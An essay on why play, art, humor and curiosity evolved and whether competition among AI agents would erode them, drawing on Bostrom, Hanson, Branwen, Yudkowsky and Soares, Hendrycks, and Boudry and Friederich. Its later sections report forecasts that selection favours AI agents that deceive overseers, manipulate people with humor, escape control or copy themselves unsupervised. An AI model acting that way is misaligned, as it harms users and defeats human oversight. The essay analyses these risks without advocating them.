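# Play, Art, Humor and Curiosity: Why They Evolved and Whether Competing AI Agents Would Keep Them

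## The four traits, and what it means for a trait to have a function

Play, art, humor and curiosity take time and energy without immediately providing food, safety or offspring. Art and jokes belong mainly to humans, but many other animals play and show curiosity. *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (Burghardt, 2010) describes a Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington that shook old shoes the way a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and a large turtle that banged a basketball around its tank for years. Biologists keep finding play in species other than mammals, including the octopuses in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025).

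Evolutionary biologists find it puzzling that so many animals do these things. Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when its bearers leave more offspring, and an animal that wastes energy has less of it for growing, feeding and breeding. Over generations, selection should therefore remove a habit that uses energy without benefiting the animal. Biologists disagree about whether these activities do benefit the animal or persist for some other reason.

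### What the activities cost

An eleven-week-old kitten crouches, creeps forward and pounces on a dead leaf, though the leaf is not food and the kitten is not hungry. In *The time and energy costs of play behaviour in the cat*, Martin (1984) measured how much time and energy kittens of about this age used in play. Play took up an average of 9 percent of their time and about 4 percent of the energy they used in a day (9 percent at most), excluding the energy used for growth.

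*Play Will Persist*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a higher estimate of 2 to 15 percent of a young animal's daily calories. It also cites a researcher named Harcourt, who saw southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26 of them. Of those 26, 22 had been playing in shallow pools just before the attack and seemed not to notice the other animals fleeing. This suggests that play is dangerous, but if the pups spent most of their time in the pools playing, most of the dead would have been players even if play added no danger.

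A single object can show how much labor art takes. The Lion Man, an ivory figure with a human-like body and the head of a cave lion, comes from a cave in southern Germany and is about 40,000 years old. According to Google Arts & Culture, experiments with the material and form suggest that the carving took around 400 hours, and the object had no practical purpose. Neil MacGregor, a former director of the British Museum, has asked why a community on the edge of subsistence would devote so much labor to it. A writer for the Orkney Archaeology Society disputes that its makers struggled merely to survive. If they had time to spare, 400 hours was less of a sacrifice, and there is less to explain. The claim that the figure had no practical purpose is also a guess, because its makers left no account of themselves.

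The burden of humor is harder to measure. A small child shrieks with laughter while her father chases her around a table, and thirty years later she laughs with a stranger in a queue over a remark that was hardly a joke. *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals*, a review of the research, reports that people laugh in a wide range of everyday dealings with friends and strangers. It also finds that laughter in early childhood often comes with play, where it resembles the play expressions of other animals. Each laugh takes only a little time and attention and makes a noise that carries, but people laugh again and again.

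In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. Participants watched short films of magic tricks, then saw a wheel of fortune with the odds marked on it and chose whether to gamble. Winning meant a chance to learn how the trick was done, and losing meant a shock at the end of the session, the strength of which had been demonstrated beforehand. People accepted less often when the risk of a shock was higher, and more often when they said they were more curious. In the first experiment, with 32 participants, curiosity predicted their choices about as well as appetite did in parallel trials where the prize was food and the participants had gone without eating. A follow-up with 29 people found no sign that curiosity had made them misjudge the odds. They knowingly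 risked a shock to learn something they had no use for. But a calibrated laboratory shock is a mild harm, so these results don't show how much real danger people would accept out of curiosity.

Rhesus macaques also give up some of a liquid reward for information of no strategic benefit, according to earlier work reviewed in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward. Two buttons each made a puppet appear, and the buttons differed in how much the puppet's position varied at random. When the animals could perceive the difference, their choices shifted toward the button with the intermediate amount of variation.

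### Function, by-product and motivational proxy

A trait has many effects, and only some of them are its function. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept it. Suppose that some kittens inherit a stronger tendency to pounce on small moving things, that they grow into better hunters because of it, and that better hunters raise more young. The tendency then spreads, and better hunting is its function. Pouncing on a leaf also warms the kitten, shreds the leaf and amuses anybody who is watching, but these effects are not functions unless they too helped the tendency to spread. (The last is less far-fetched than it looks in a domestic animal, since people may have fed and bred the kittens that they enjoyed watching.)

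A trait's function in this sense depends on its history. A trait can still have a function when the conditions that made it useful have gone and it no longer helps its bearer. It can also be useful today in a way that played no part in its origin.

A by-product is a trait that has no function of its own but comes along with one that does. The usual example is the heart's thump. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the noise comes with the pumping. The kitten's pounce on a leaf may be a by-product too. A hunter needs a reflex that fires quickly at small, fast, rustling things. A reflex loose enough to catch every mouse will also fire at some leaves, and a wasted pounce does less harm than a missed meal. On this account, selection favored pouncing on mice, and pouncing on leaves came along with it.

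The distinction matters when someone argues that a trait must have a function because it has large disadvantages. Hanson reasons this way about play, concluding that it must also bring large benefits. Martin disputes the premise. He found the disadvantages modest, and suggests that play may bring only minor benefits that still outweigh them. The inference itself may also fail if play is a by-product. If an animal's leaf-pouncing comes bundled with its hunting reflex, the mice it catches make up for the disadvantages of both, and selection cannot remove one without damaging the other. So large disadvantages are evidence of a function only to the extent that selection could have removed the trait separately.

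By-products can also acquire a function later. Burghardt sorts play into three levels. At the lowest, play arises from boredom, immaturity or spare energy and need not have any lasting effect, good or bad. At the next, it keeps body and mind in condition, and at the highest it may be crucial for reaching developmental milestones. He suggests that in some lineages play began without benefits and later gained a function through selection. He also thinks that play as a whole has no single function and perhaps none at all, and he concedes that researchers cannot yet say which play belongs at which level.

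A kitten pounces because pouncing is fun, or at least because something in its brain rewards it, not in order to become a better hunter. It presumably has no idea that it will ever need to hunt. Such a feeling or reward is a motivational proxy, meaning that it steers behavior toward something useful without representing the useful thing. Hunger is a familiar example, since an animal can eat well without knowing about calories. Curiosity may work the same way. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines it as a desire for information that brings no immediate tangible benefit, and says that evolution or individual development may have instilled this desire because information is generally useful. A proxy still drives behavior when the benefit is absent, which would explain why a person will risk a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

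The question "Why does the kitten pounce on the leaf?" has two answers, and both can be true at once, though people sometimes treat them as rivals. The first is the kitten's motive: pouncing is fun. The second is how the behavior evolved. Perhaps kittens that pounced became better hunters, or perhaps pouncing was a by-product of the hunting reflex. Behavior that an animal engages in for its own sake is called autotelic. The word describes only the motive, so a kitten's pounce can be wholly autotelic and still have evolved because it helped earlier cats catch mice.

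### How to tell that an animal is playing

Motives are hard to see from outside, and this has distorted the study of play. As Pellis and Pellis observe, the more an animal resembles us, the more readily people call its autotelic behavior play. A puppy gets the benefit of the doubt and a turtle does not. Burghardt drew up five criteria to replace such impressions, and a behavior has to satisfy every one of them, in at least one respect, before he will call it play:

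1. It does not fully serve survival in the form or setting in which it occurs. The kitten cannot eat the leaf.
2. The animal does it spontaneously, or willingly, or for pleasure, or for its own sake; any one of these is enough. Nobody makes the kitten pounce.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or clumsy, or come too early in life. The kitten leaves out the killing bite, and pounces weeks before it could live by hunting.
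4. The animal repeats it, with variations, during at least part of its life. A single odd leap does not count, and neither does the fixed pacing of a caged animal.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free of serious stress, and when no strong rival urge such as hunger or fear is at work. Mild stress, boredom included, may even encourage it.

The first criterion on this list concerns only current survival, so a behavior can meet it and still have a function that benefits the animal months later, as practice would. The second accepts signs of willingness other than pleasure, so a biologist can recognize play in a fish without first settling what the fish feels.

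Burghardt's criteria for play are broad enough to include gourmet cooking, doodling and an infant's first attempts at walking, so they cover a good deal of art and some of the most useful learning in a human life. Moraes, Valentova and Varella (2022) point out in *The Evolution of Playfulness, Play and Play-Like Phenomena* that several languages also use their word for play to refer to sports, the arts and humor. This overlap does not mean that the four traits share a function, or that each has only one.

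### What the traits might be for

Six proposals recur in the literature on the four traits. The oldest prominent one is practice, as when a kitten rehearses on leaves what it will later do to mice. Karl Groos popularized this idea with a book on animal play in 1898. Exploration is a different benefit, since a kitten that bats at leaves, string and beetles learns what the things around it do, including things no adult cat will hunt. The costly-signaling proposal is that a song, a carving or a joke is a display that others believe because anyone without the necessary skill, health or resources could not produce it. The peacock's tail is the textbook case in animals, and Moraes and colleagues note that researchers often use sexual selection, the choice of mates and the rivalry for them, to investigate the origins of art, humor and sport. The social-bonding proposal is that playing, singing and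 laughing together build trust and teach individuals how to get along. *Are These Cats Playing?*, a review of play between cats, lists socialization as a widely acknowledged function of play, along with training the body and mind. The error-detection proposal, which concerns humor, is that a joke leads the listener into a false assumption and then exposes it, and that amusement is the reward for catching the mistake. The last proposal is that a trait has no function and is a by-product of something else.

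These explanations can all be true of the same behavior. Two kittens chasing the same leaf may be practicing, exploring and bonding at once, and their readiness to chase leaves may still have begun as a misfire.

### Animals and optimized agents

An optimized agent is one, usually an AI system, that keeps or loses traits through training, design or competition, depending on how well it performs. Animals under natural selection loosely fit this definition, but two differences matter for the future of the four traits.

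One is that a machine's learned skills can be copied. A cat that has become a superb hunter passes on her genes but not her skill, and her kittens have to start again by pouncing on leaves. A trained AI system is essentially a file of numbers, so copying the file copies everything the system has learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that artificial intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, and that each copy would need no time to mature because it would be identical to the original. Such AIs would have no childhood, which is when most animals do most of their playing.

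The other difference is that a designer can choose a machine's motives, though imperfectly. A cat inherits its proxies and cannot decide to hunt for calories instead of the thrill. The builder of an AI system decides what its training rewards, and can add a reward for novelty or leave it out. Choosing a motive is less reliable than copying a skill, because the system may come to pursue something other than what its builder meant to reward, much as selection for surviving offspring produced a cat that likes chasing leaves.

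If optimized agents competed for work, resources or the favor of the people who run them, would they keep play, art, humor and curiosity? Bostrom worked out a scenario in which they would find a more efficient way to do the useful part of these activities and drop the rest. Hanson, replying to fears of this kind, argued that the traits would persist because their functions would last. The traits might also persist because whoever selects the agents may want them to have such traits.

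## The case that competing AI agents would lose these traits

There are two arguments that competing AI agents would lose play, art, humor and curiosity, and people often confuse them. The argument from selection is that agents that don't use resources on such things will outcompete agents that do. The argument from substitution is that an engineered agent can get the useful results of play or curiosity in some other way that uses fewer resources, so it doesn't need the traits.

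### Selection: hobbyists against full-time workers

Bostrom argues that life could keep growing more complex and intelligent while everything people value about it disappears. He rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing better things because it has led from microbes to minds. In one future he imagines, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the things people enjoy for their own sake are gone, including humor, games, art, friendship and scientific discovery. People's taste for these things evolved because it helped their ancestors leave offspring, but Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that it will keep helping. The fittest worker of the future may be one who does dull, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Such workers might well be conscious, but their lives would hold little of what makes life worth living.

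Bostrom argues that people can spend time on hobbies now partly because human desires are poorly adapted to the modern world. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any man does. People evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, and with birth control these no longer produce the largest possible families. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium. He expects that if technology and society stopped changing, people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception.

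The disequilibrium helps to keep people rich. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and humans reproduce slowly and often want few children. Neither limit applies to software. Bostrom thinks that a population of AI systems, or of "uploads" (hypothetical software copies of human brains), could double in days or less. A population that doubled every week would multiply more than four quadrillion times in a year, and no economy could keep up. Even a civilization that spread through space at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than exponential copying would add agents. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until agents could barely pay for their upkeep and could not afford hobbies that earned nothing.

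People in the Pleistocene already had many of these seemingly useless hobbies, and Bostrom does not claim that the disequilibrium created them. He considers the idea that they served to display hard-to-fake qualities, but doubts that advanced agents would need to prove themselves this way.

The hobbyists come from a companion scenario in which uploads hire specialized software to do their arithmetic, and later their talking and deciding. The hobbyists prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so over time they lose out. Bostrom calls agents that keep both consciousness and interests of this kind "eudaemonic agents".

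A small disadvantage is enough to make these traits rare if agents copy themselves quickly. Suppose that hobbyists, which spend some of their resources on games and jokes, compete for a fixed supply of computing power with an equal number of full-time workers. Every agent copies itself once a week, and the workers leave 4 percent more copies as a result of spending nothing on play. After 18 weeks the workers outnumber the hobbyists two to one, and after three and a half years, by more than a thousand to one. In a species with a generation of 25 years, the same change would take over four thousand years. These figures are invented, and they assume that games and jokes bring no benefit at all. Kittens spend a similar share of their energy on play, yet cats still play, either because the benefits make up for the energy used or because selection cannot remove play without changing other traits.

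Bostrom distinguishes two ways the workers might outcompete the eudaemonic agents. In the first, the workers gradually acquire the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents keep their resources and may be as numerous as ever, but the workers multiply until the eudaemonic agents make up a negligible share of the population and own a negligible share of its wealth. Play and art would then survive only within this small minority. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could keep their resources forever, though he allows that strict property rights might protect them. He considers even this second outcome a disaster, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

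The traits could also disappear without anyone dying. Bostrom notes that some eudaemonic agents might survive by losing their inclinations or permanently suppressing them. Whole societies might also cut back on leisure because they foresee that a harder-working rival would otherwise overtake them.

He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. He says he wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and that there is no strong reason to believe or doubt that future conditions would favor the workers by default. He also thinks a society could prevent the outcome by changing what competition rewards.

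Recent versions of the argument are more general. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic on the character of its Claude models, discussed the argument in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He starts from the premise that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so whenever competitors can trade some goodness for some power, those who do gain an advantage. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview released later that year, he compares the process to a company that cuts vacation to the minimum that keeps its staff productive, then abolishes vacation once it finds a way to build workers who don't need it.

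Carlsmith also argues that competition can't be trusted to keep jokes and music just because it gave them to us. He imagines a small fish that gives rise to a medium-sized fish, which is now deciding whether to give rise to a big fish that will eat it. The medium-sized fish can be glad that the process got this far and still have good reason to stop it.

An agent that loves games could try to compete by working as hard as its rivals until it had secured its resources, and playing afterward. This plan relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith suspects the assumption fails against agents that want only to grow, which he calls locusts. If burning up a galaxy's resources would get a fleet to the next galaxy 1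 percent sooner, locusts would burn them. Agents that wanted the galaxy for something else would have to fall behind or destroy what they were competing for. They could not negotiate a truce, because the locusts don't regard the waste as a loss.

Whether speed is really an advantage in this way depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise. He is also unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and he considers it an open question whether consciousness, beauty and creativity come with that kind of competence. So even in his worst case the locusts would still do the work of curiosity, but he worries that they might lose whatever that work doesn't require.

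Agents can face this selection without being in space or fighting over territory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how competition can favor undesirable dispositions in AI agents when selection depends on relative performance, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which people instill alignment in AI systems and natural selection then erodes it. Alignment here means roughly that the systems keep benefiting people. In the model, it lasts only while people keep rewarding it, and as AI systems multiply, a limited supply of human correction has to cover more of them. A sense of humor that developers trained into their systems might erode in the same way, although jokes that users enjoy may be easier to keep rewarding than good behavior that nobody sees.

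### Substitution: the kitten and the catbot

The second argument is based on what the traits do. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a kitten has to play only because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skill and must practice while it can miss a pounce without starving.

A robot cat, or "catbot", can inherit the skill because a factory can load the same trained neural network into every new body. The bodies will differ slightly; one may have a stiffer leg than another. Branwen's solution is domain randomization, which means training the network in simulations whose physical details vary at random. Because the conditions keep changing, the network has to learn to adjust quickly, and the real world is then one more variation. He cites Dactyl, a robotic hand, and DeepMind's soccer-playing robots, which adapt within seconds, whereas a newborn kitten needs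 at least half a year to become a competent hunter. Unlike a kitten, a catbot that failed to adapt could draw on the recorded experience of every other catbot.

This is a strong argument about practice, but animals may play for other reasons. If play also builds social bonds, copying an adult's skill would not help two catbots get to know each other. It also would not teach them about an object that no catbot has encountered. The first catbot also arguably played, since it learned its skill by trial and error in a simulation where mistakes did little harm, much like a kitten playing with a leaf.

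Branwen treats curiosity in the same way. An animal benefits from it only under certain conditions: the world must be unpredictable, though not so unpredictable that learning is useless, and the animal must be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the knowledge to pay off. Plants fail the second condition. The young are more curious than the old because they have longer to benefit. Where any of the conditions is missing, he expects no curiosity to emerge, and he lists five ways in which a neural network might do without it:

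1. It may learn enough from existing records. Humans have filmed themselves doing foolish things for years, and a network can learn from the footage without repeating the stunts.
2. It may learn enough in simulation.
3. A large fleet of robots may run into enough unusual situations in the course of ordinary work, if all of them share what they learn.
4. It may be enough to act at random now and then. The simplest such method, called epsilon-greedy, takes the best known option most of the time and a random one otherwise.
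5. The population may explore while no individual does. In a method called posterior sampling, each robot receives one hypothesis about the world, with likelier hypotheses going to more robots, and acts on it without wavering until it succeeds or is wrecked. The shared network then learns from the outcome.

The last item is the most surprising, because each robot commits completely to one option. If the evidence favors the barn over the field as a place to find mice by seven to three, about 700 of a thousand robots go to the barn and 300 to the field, and none of them ever considers the other place. As a group, they explore efficiently.

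As evidence, Branwen points out that language models such as GPT-4 do very well although nobody designed a curiosity drive into them. This shows how capable a system can become by learning from human records. But the people who made those records were often curious, so learning from them, the first item on his list, relies on human curiosity more than it replaces it, and it gives little help with questions that no human has explored.

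Branwen himself has argued that the replacement may use a lot of computing power. In *AI Daydreaming* he proposes that AI systems might need a constant background process in which one model looks for unexpected links between things the system knows and another discards the worthless ones, which would be most of them. He suggests that developers may have to spend most of their computing power on this "wasteful" search to get real innovation. Such a system would do something very like idle musing but might still have no feeling of curiosity, so substitution could remove the feeling without removing the waste.

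### Calculating what an answer is worth

The most developed version of the substitution argument from the past two years is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* responds to people who hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would share human feelings. It accepts that such a system would have to investigate things it doesn't understand, but denies that it would have to enjoy doing so.

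The enjoyment, in their view, does a job that an agent could also do by estimating the value of information, meaning how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it acts. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by a bridge, which takes 10 minutes, or go around, which takes 25. There is a 20 percent chance that the bridge is closed, in which case the robot would have to turn back and the whole trip would take 60 minutes. Without further information, the robot should try the bridge, which takes 20 minutes on average. If it could find out beforehand whether the bridge was open, it would choose the faster route each time and average 13 minutes. The information is worth 7 minutes, so the robot should check only if checking takes less time than that. Information that could not change its decision is worth nothing. By that measure, the volunteers who risked an electric shock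 to learn the secret of a magic trick did so for worthless information, unless they valued knowing it for its own sake.

Some discoveries are impossible to foresee, as when someone digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could allow for such discoveries without humanlike curiosity. People know these stories, so an AI could know them too. It could learn that information sometimes proves valuable for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside some effort for finding it. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, investigate discolored ground only when digging takes little effort, and revise both policies as results came in. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity evolved long before science existed and is badly tuned. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts,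 and students are bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

The reply works for any kind of surprise that has a track record. It gives less guidance in an unprecedented situation, but past situations also shaped evolved curiosity, so the objection applies equally to the kitten and the machine. The amount of calculation required is a harder problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by the systems theorist Heylighen, argues that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome of a real decision, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. Animals manage with many partial signals, such as taste, pain and curiosity, each of which rules out some bad choices with little computation. An AI that always investigates squawking has also stopped calculating, and is following a rule of thumb that serves the same function as a motivational proxy.

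The remaining difference is whether the agent would drop the rule once it stopped being useful. Beren Millidge made a similar point about cooperation in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. He argued that people follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft, and that agents with enough computing power might have no use for such rules. If he is right, and if curiosity resembles cooperation in this respect, the feeling of curiosity is most likely to last in agents that have to limit how much they compute.

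Yudkowsky and Soares expect calculation to prevail over curiosity because an agent with limited resources has a reason to use them efficiently, whatever it wants. An AI that started out curious might replace the drive with something that wasted no time on puzzle games. An AI that started out without the drive would have no reason to add it, any more than a person would take a pill to feel delight at opening car doors. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent will resist changing what it ultimately wants, since its present goals would suffer. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to give up that value. They allow for this in a footnote, saying that the pressure toward efficiency applies to agents that don't already prefer to investigate in an emotional way. So whether an agent stays curious depends heavily on what it values at the start,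 which depends on its training.

They concede that language models might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth finding out. They consider pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, though not a certain one, and are more confident that any such instincts would differ from human curiosity. An older post on the forum LessWrong, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes between behaving as a curious person does, having a drive to do so, and valuing curiosity as an end. One commenter objected that although a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behavior, somebody has to train it first, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way for a learner to improve. If so, the drive might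 be present by default, and the question would be whether the finished system would keep it.

The authors extend the argument to most of human psychology, but it is weaker for humor than for curiosity. They can name what curiosity does and another way to do it, but they can name neither for humor. They observe that scientists still disagree about what humor is for, and infer that its role must have been so particular that AI systems with other goals would be unlikely to share it. That is a reason to doubt that machines would reinvent human humor, but it doesn't identify another way to do what humor does.

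### How the two arguments can come apart

Selection could eliminate a trait even if nothing replaces it. If joking was useful only among small bands of talking primates, or was never useful, it would use an AI agent's resources without any benefit, and competition would remove it. A trait can also be replaced without competition. A single AI system with no rivals might learn from records and simulations, estimate the value of each new fact, and never have a reason to play. Where competition is mild, a trait can survive even when more efficient substitutes exist, just as people still knit although they can buy cardigans.

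The arguments are strongest together, because once agents have a good substitute for a useful trait, keeping the trait is wasteful and competition selects against it. Competition favors keeping a trait if its function still matters and nothing else performs it as efficiently.

The selection argument requires that agents compete hard for something scarce and that their success depend on output alone. Heylighen disputes the second condition for present AI systems. He argues that people choose technologies for how well they satisfy users, so AI has evolved to please people rather than to survive on its own. An agent that is good at conversation might then beat a duller one that does the same work slightly faster. The argument also requires that the traits use more resources than they bring in, which depends on what play achieves in animals and on whether a changing world keeps exploration worthwhile.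 Finally, the traits must be separable from abilities the agent needs. If amusement is tied to the ability to notice one's own mistakes, an agent cannot lose one without damaging the other.

The substitution argument depends on correctly identifying what each trait does. A catbot that inherits hunting skill has replaced play only if the purpose of play was to develop that skill, and easier ways to prove quality can replace art only if art was a way of showing off. The replacement must also differ in kind from the trait, which is doubtful for simulated practice, and use fewer resources, including computing. Lastly, training has to produce agents that use the replacement. Experiments that reward learning systems for novelty test this directly by showing when a curiosity drive helps a machine learn and when it hinders it.

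## The case that the traits would persist

Play, art, humor and curiosity could survive competition because they stay useful, as Hanson argues, or because people choose to build and copy AI systems that joke and explore. The second argument comes from a dispute over how natural selection would affect AI systems.

### Lasting function

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends the future he describes in his book *The Age of Em*. An em is an emulated human mind, which Bostrom would call an upload. Hanson expects ems to compete so hard that their wages fall nearly to subsistence, and many people fear that such a world would have no room for laughter, music, banter, stories or hobbies. He replies that foragers and farmers also lived near subsistence, and they played a great deal. Many animals do too, and nearly all of them live in competitive worlds with little to spare.

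Hanson infers that play must bring large benefits because it is widespread and burdensome, though he admits that biologists disagree about which benefits matter most. His inference would fail if play were a by-product that selection could not remove. But according to a passage he quotes, many groups of animals have lost play or reduced it as they evolved. Selection can apparently remove play, so play that has lasted for millions of years has probably been worth having. The same evidence also counts against him, because it means that play can disappear when conditions change.

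Hanson argues that people readily expect play to vanish because it feels like an extra to the player, whatever its function. Players enter a "magic circle" in which they feel safe, attend to pleasure and try a wider variety of behavior than usual. They break off when something serious needs doing, and stop for longer when they are depressed or starving.

He expects ems to use play to learn and practice the usual ways of doing things and to discover new ones. They would also use it to signal loyalty, build trust, learn to coordinate, settle who ranks above whom, and hint at what they would rather not say outright.

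Hanson concludes that ems would play about as much as people have through most of history, "at least during the early em era". An em is a copy of somebody's brain, so it would start out with that person's taste for games and jokes. An employer who wanted humorless ems would have to remove the sense of humor without damaging anything else, and might not know how. AI systems that are not copies of people would not inherit these tastes. A warehouse robot, for example, has only the motives that its training gave it. Language models fall somewhere in between because they learn from human writing, which is full of jokes and games, but learning how people joke is not the same as wanting to joke.

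For most AI systems, then, the argument rests entirely on the traits' uses, and some of these carry over better than others. Practice carries over worst. Even an em would need less of it than a person does, because a firm that wanted a thousand em surgeons could train one and copy it. Discovery carries over better, since no agent starts out knowing everything, though Branwen's fleet of single-minded robots could make discoveries without any of them playing. Trust matters to agents that cannot inspect one another, especially those that belong to rival companies, though two copies of one program may have little to find out about each other. Indirect speech lets a person make an offer as a joke and take it back if it is unwelcome. Agents bargaining for different owners would benefit from doing the same only if an open refusal did some lasting harm.

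Hanson admits that he can offer little assurance that play will continue indefinitely, because it is hard to be sure of anything so far away, but he sees no good specific reason to expect play to disappear. Bostrom had offered what he considered specific reasons, including the speed at which software can copy itself and the possibility of outsourcing mental work to specialized modules. Their positions are closer than they look, since Hanson is confident only about an early period and Bostrom doesn't claim to know what happens by default. But Bostrom warns that the "long run" may be quite short for agents that reproduce so quickly. If he is right, Hanson's early era could end within a few years.

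### Selection by people and selection by nobody

Hanson and Bostrom both treat competition as an impersonal force. Today, however, people decide which AI systems to train, sell and retire. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection would shape AI systems anyway. Hendrycks, a safety researcher at the Center for AI Safety, is concerned with selfishness and not with play, but the process he describes would act on any trait that affects how widely a system spreads. It requires three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated:

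1. **Variation.** The individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, not one, because companies, armies and private users will each adapt agents to their own needs.
2. **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify an existing system, reuse its training data or imitate a competitor's product, and this is enough even if nothing reproduces in the biological sense.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks's example from outside biology is the web browser. Users deserted Internet Explorer, and Microsoft turned to a new browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

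Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average level from one generation to the next without reference to genes. The change is the sum of two terms, each divided by the average number of copies an individual leaves. The first is the covariance between an individual's trait and the number of copies it leaves. The second is the average, across individuals, of the number of copies multiplied by the average change in the trait from original to copy.

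Suppose half of a company's agents joke with customers. The company makes three copies of each joking agent and one of each humorless agent, then retires the originals. In the Price equation, the covariance between joking and the number of copies is 0.5. Dividing it by the average number of copies, 2, gives 0.25, so the share of joking agents rises from 50 percent to 75 percent. If one in five copies of a joking agent stops joking after later training, the equation's transmission term is minus 0.15, and the share rises only to 60 percent. The result is the same whether the company copied the joking agents because customers liked them or because the agents had deceived the staff.

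Hendrycks expects deception and other selfish behavior to prevail. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will tend to do better, even without selfish intentions. He thinks such traits could spread quickly because new versions of AI systems can follow one another much faster than human generations, though he allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition among AI agents. In a story illustrating the danger, he has some agents take on human traits to win people's compassion. By that reasoning, even a sense of humor might spread, as a means of manipulating people.

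In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they must therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient, while breeders who wanted fighting dogs got them. Boudry and Friederich argue that under domestication, everything depends on what the breeders want. They count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Hendrycks had given the difference between natural and artificial selection little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

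Their argument applies even better to play than to selfishness. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find floppy ears cute. Breeders have kept feeding dogs with these ears, whether or not the ears help the dog do anything. AI systems could keep their jokes in the same way, as long as people were willing to pay for the extra computing.

Competition between companies need not prevent this. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines have competed fiercely while flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it and an airline that neglected it could go bankrupt. Companies would likewise compete to make agents funnier if customers cared enough about humor. But many customers will want an agent that only processes invoices. Domestication therefore doesn't guarantee playfulness, just as Boudry and Friederich warn that it doesn't guarantee safety,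 since an army could breed AI systems for killing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce modified versions of them, and tests these versions on programming tasks. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as domestication, because people chose the tests and the scores largely determine which agents have descendants. Being funny gives an agent in that archive no advantage. If people select only for other abilities, they can eliminate a trait as thoroughly as blind competition would.

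In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them. The researchers argue that the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting, because when anyone can download and modify an AI system, selection comes from many users, hobbyists and competitors at once, which looks more like ecology than farming.

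Boudry answers that farming had no common plan either. Thousands of people bred the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and their different tastes made the breeds diverge. If he is right, play is more likely to survive with many selectors than with one, since it could persist wherever some group of users wanted it, even if most did not.

The other objection concerns intelligence. People bred animals for traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which did not make the animals harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes the worry that breeding AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only play chess, so this is less reassuring about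 agents that can write code and operate other computers.

Boudry and Friederich concede that their argument holds only while people control which systems multiply. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would be "feral", and Boudry and Friederich would expect them to evolve over many generations into the selfish, domineering agents that Hendrycks fears. They add that a very intelligent system might plan its own successors instead of submitting to blind selection. The AI would then be the breeder, and the survival of play would depend on whether the AI valued it.

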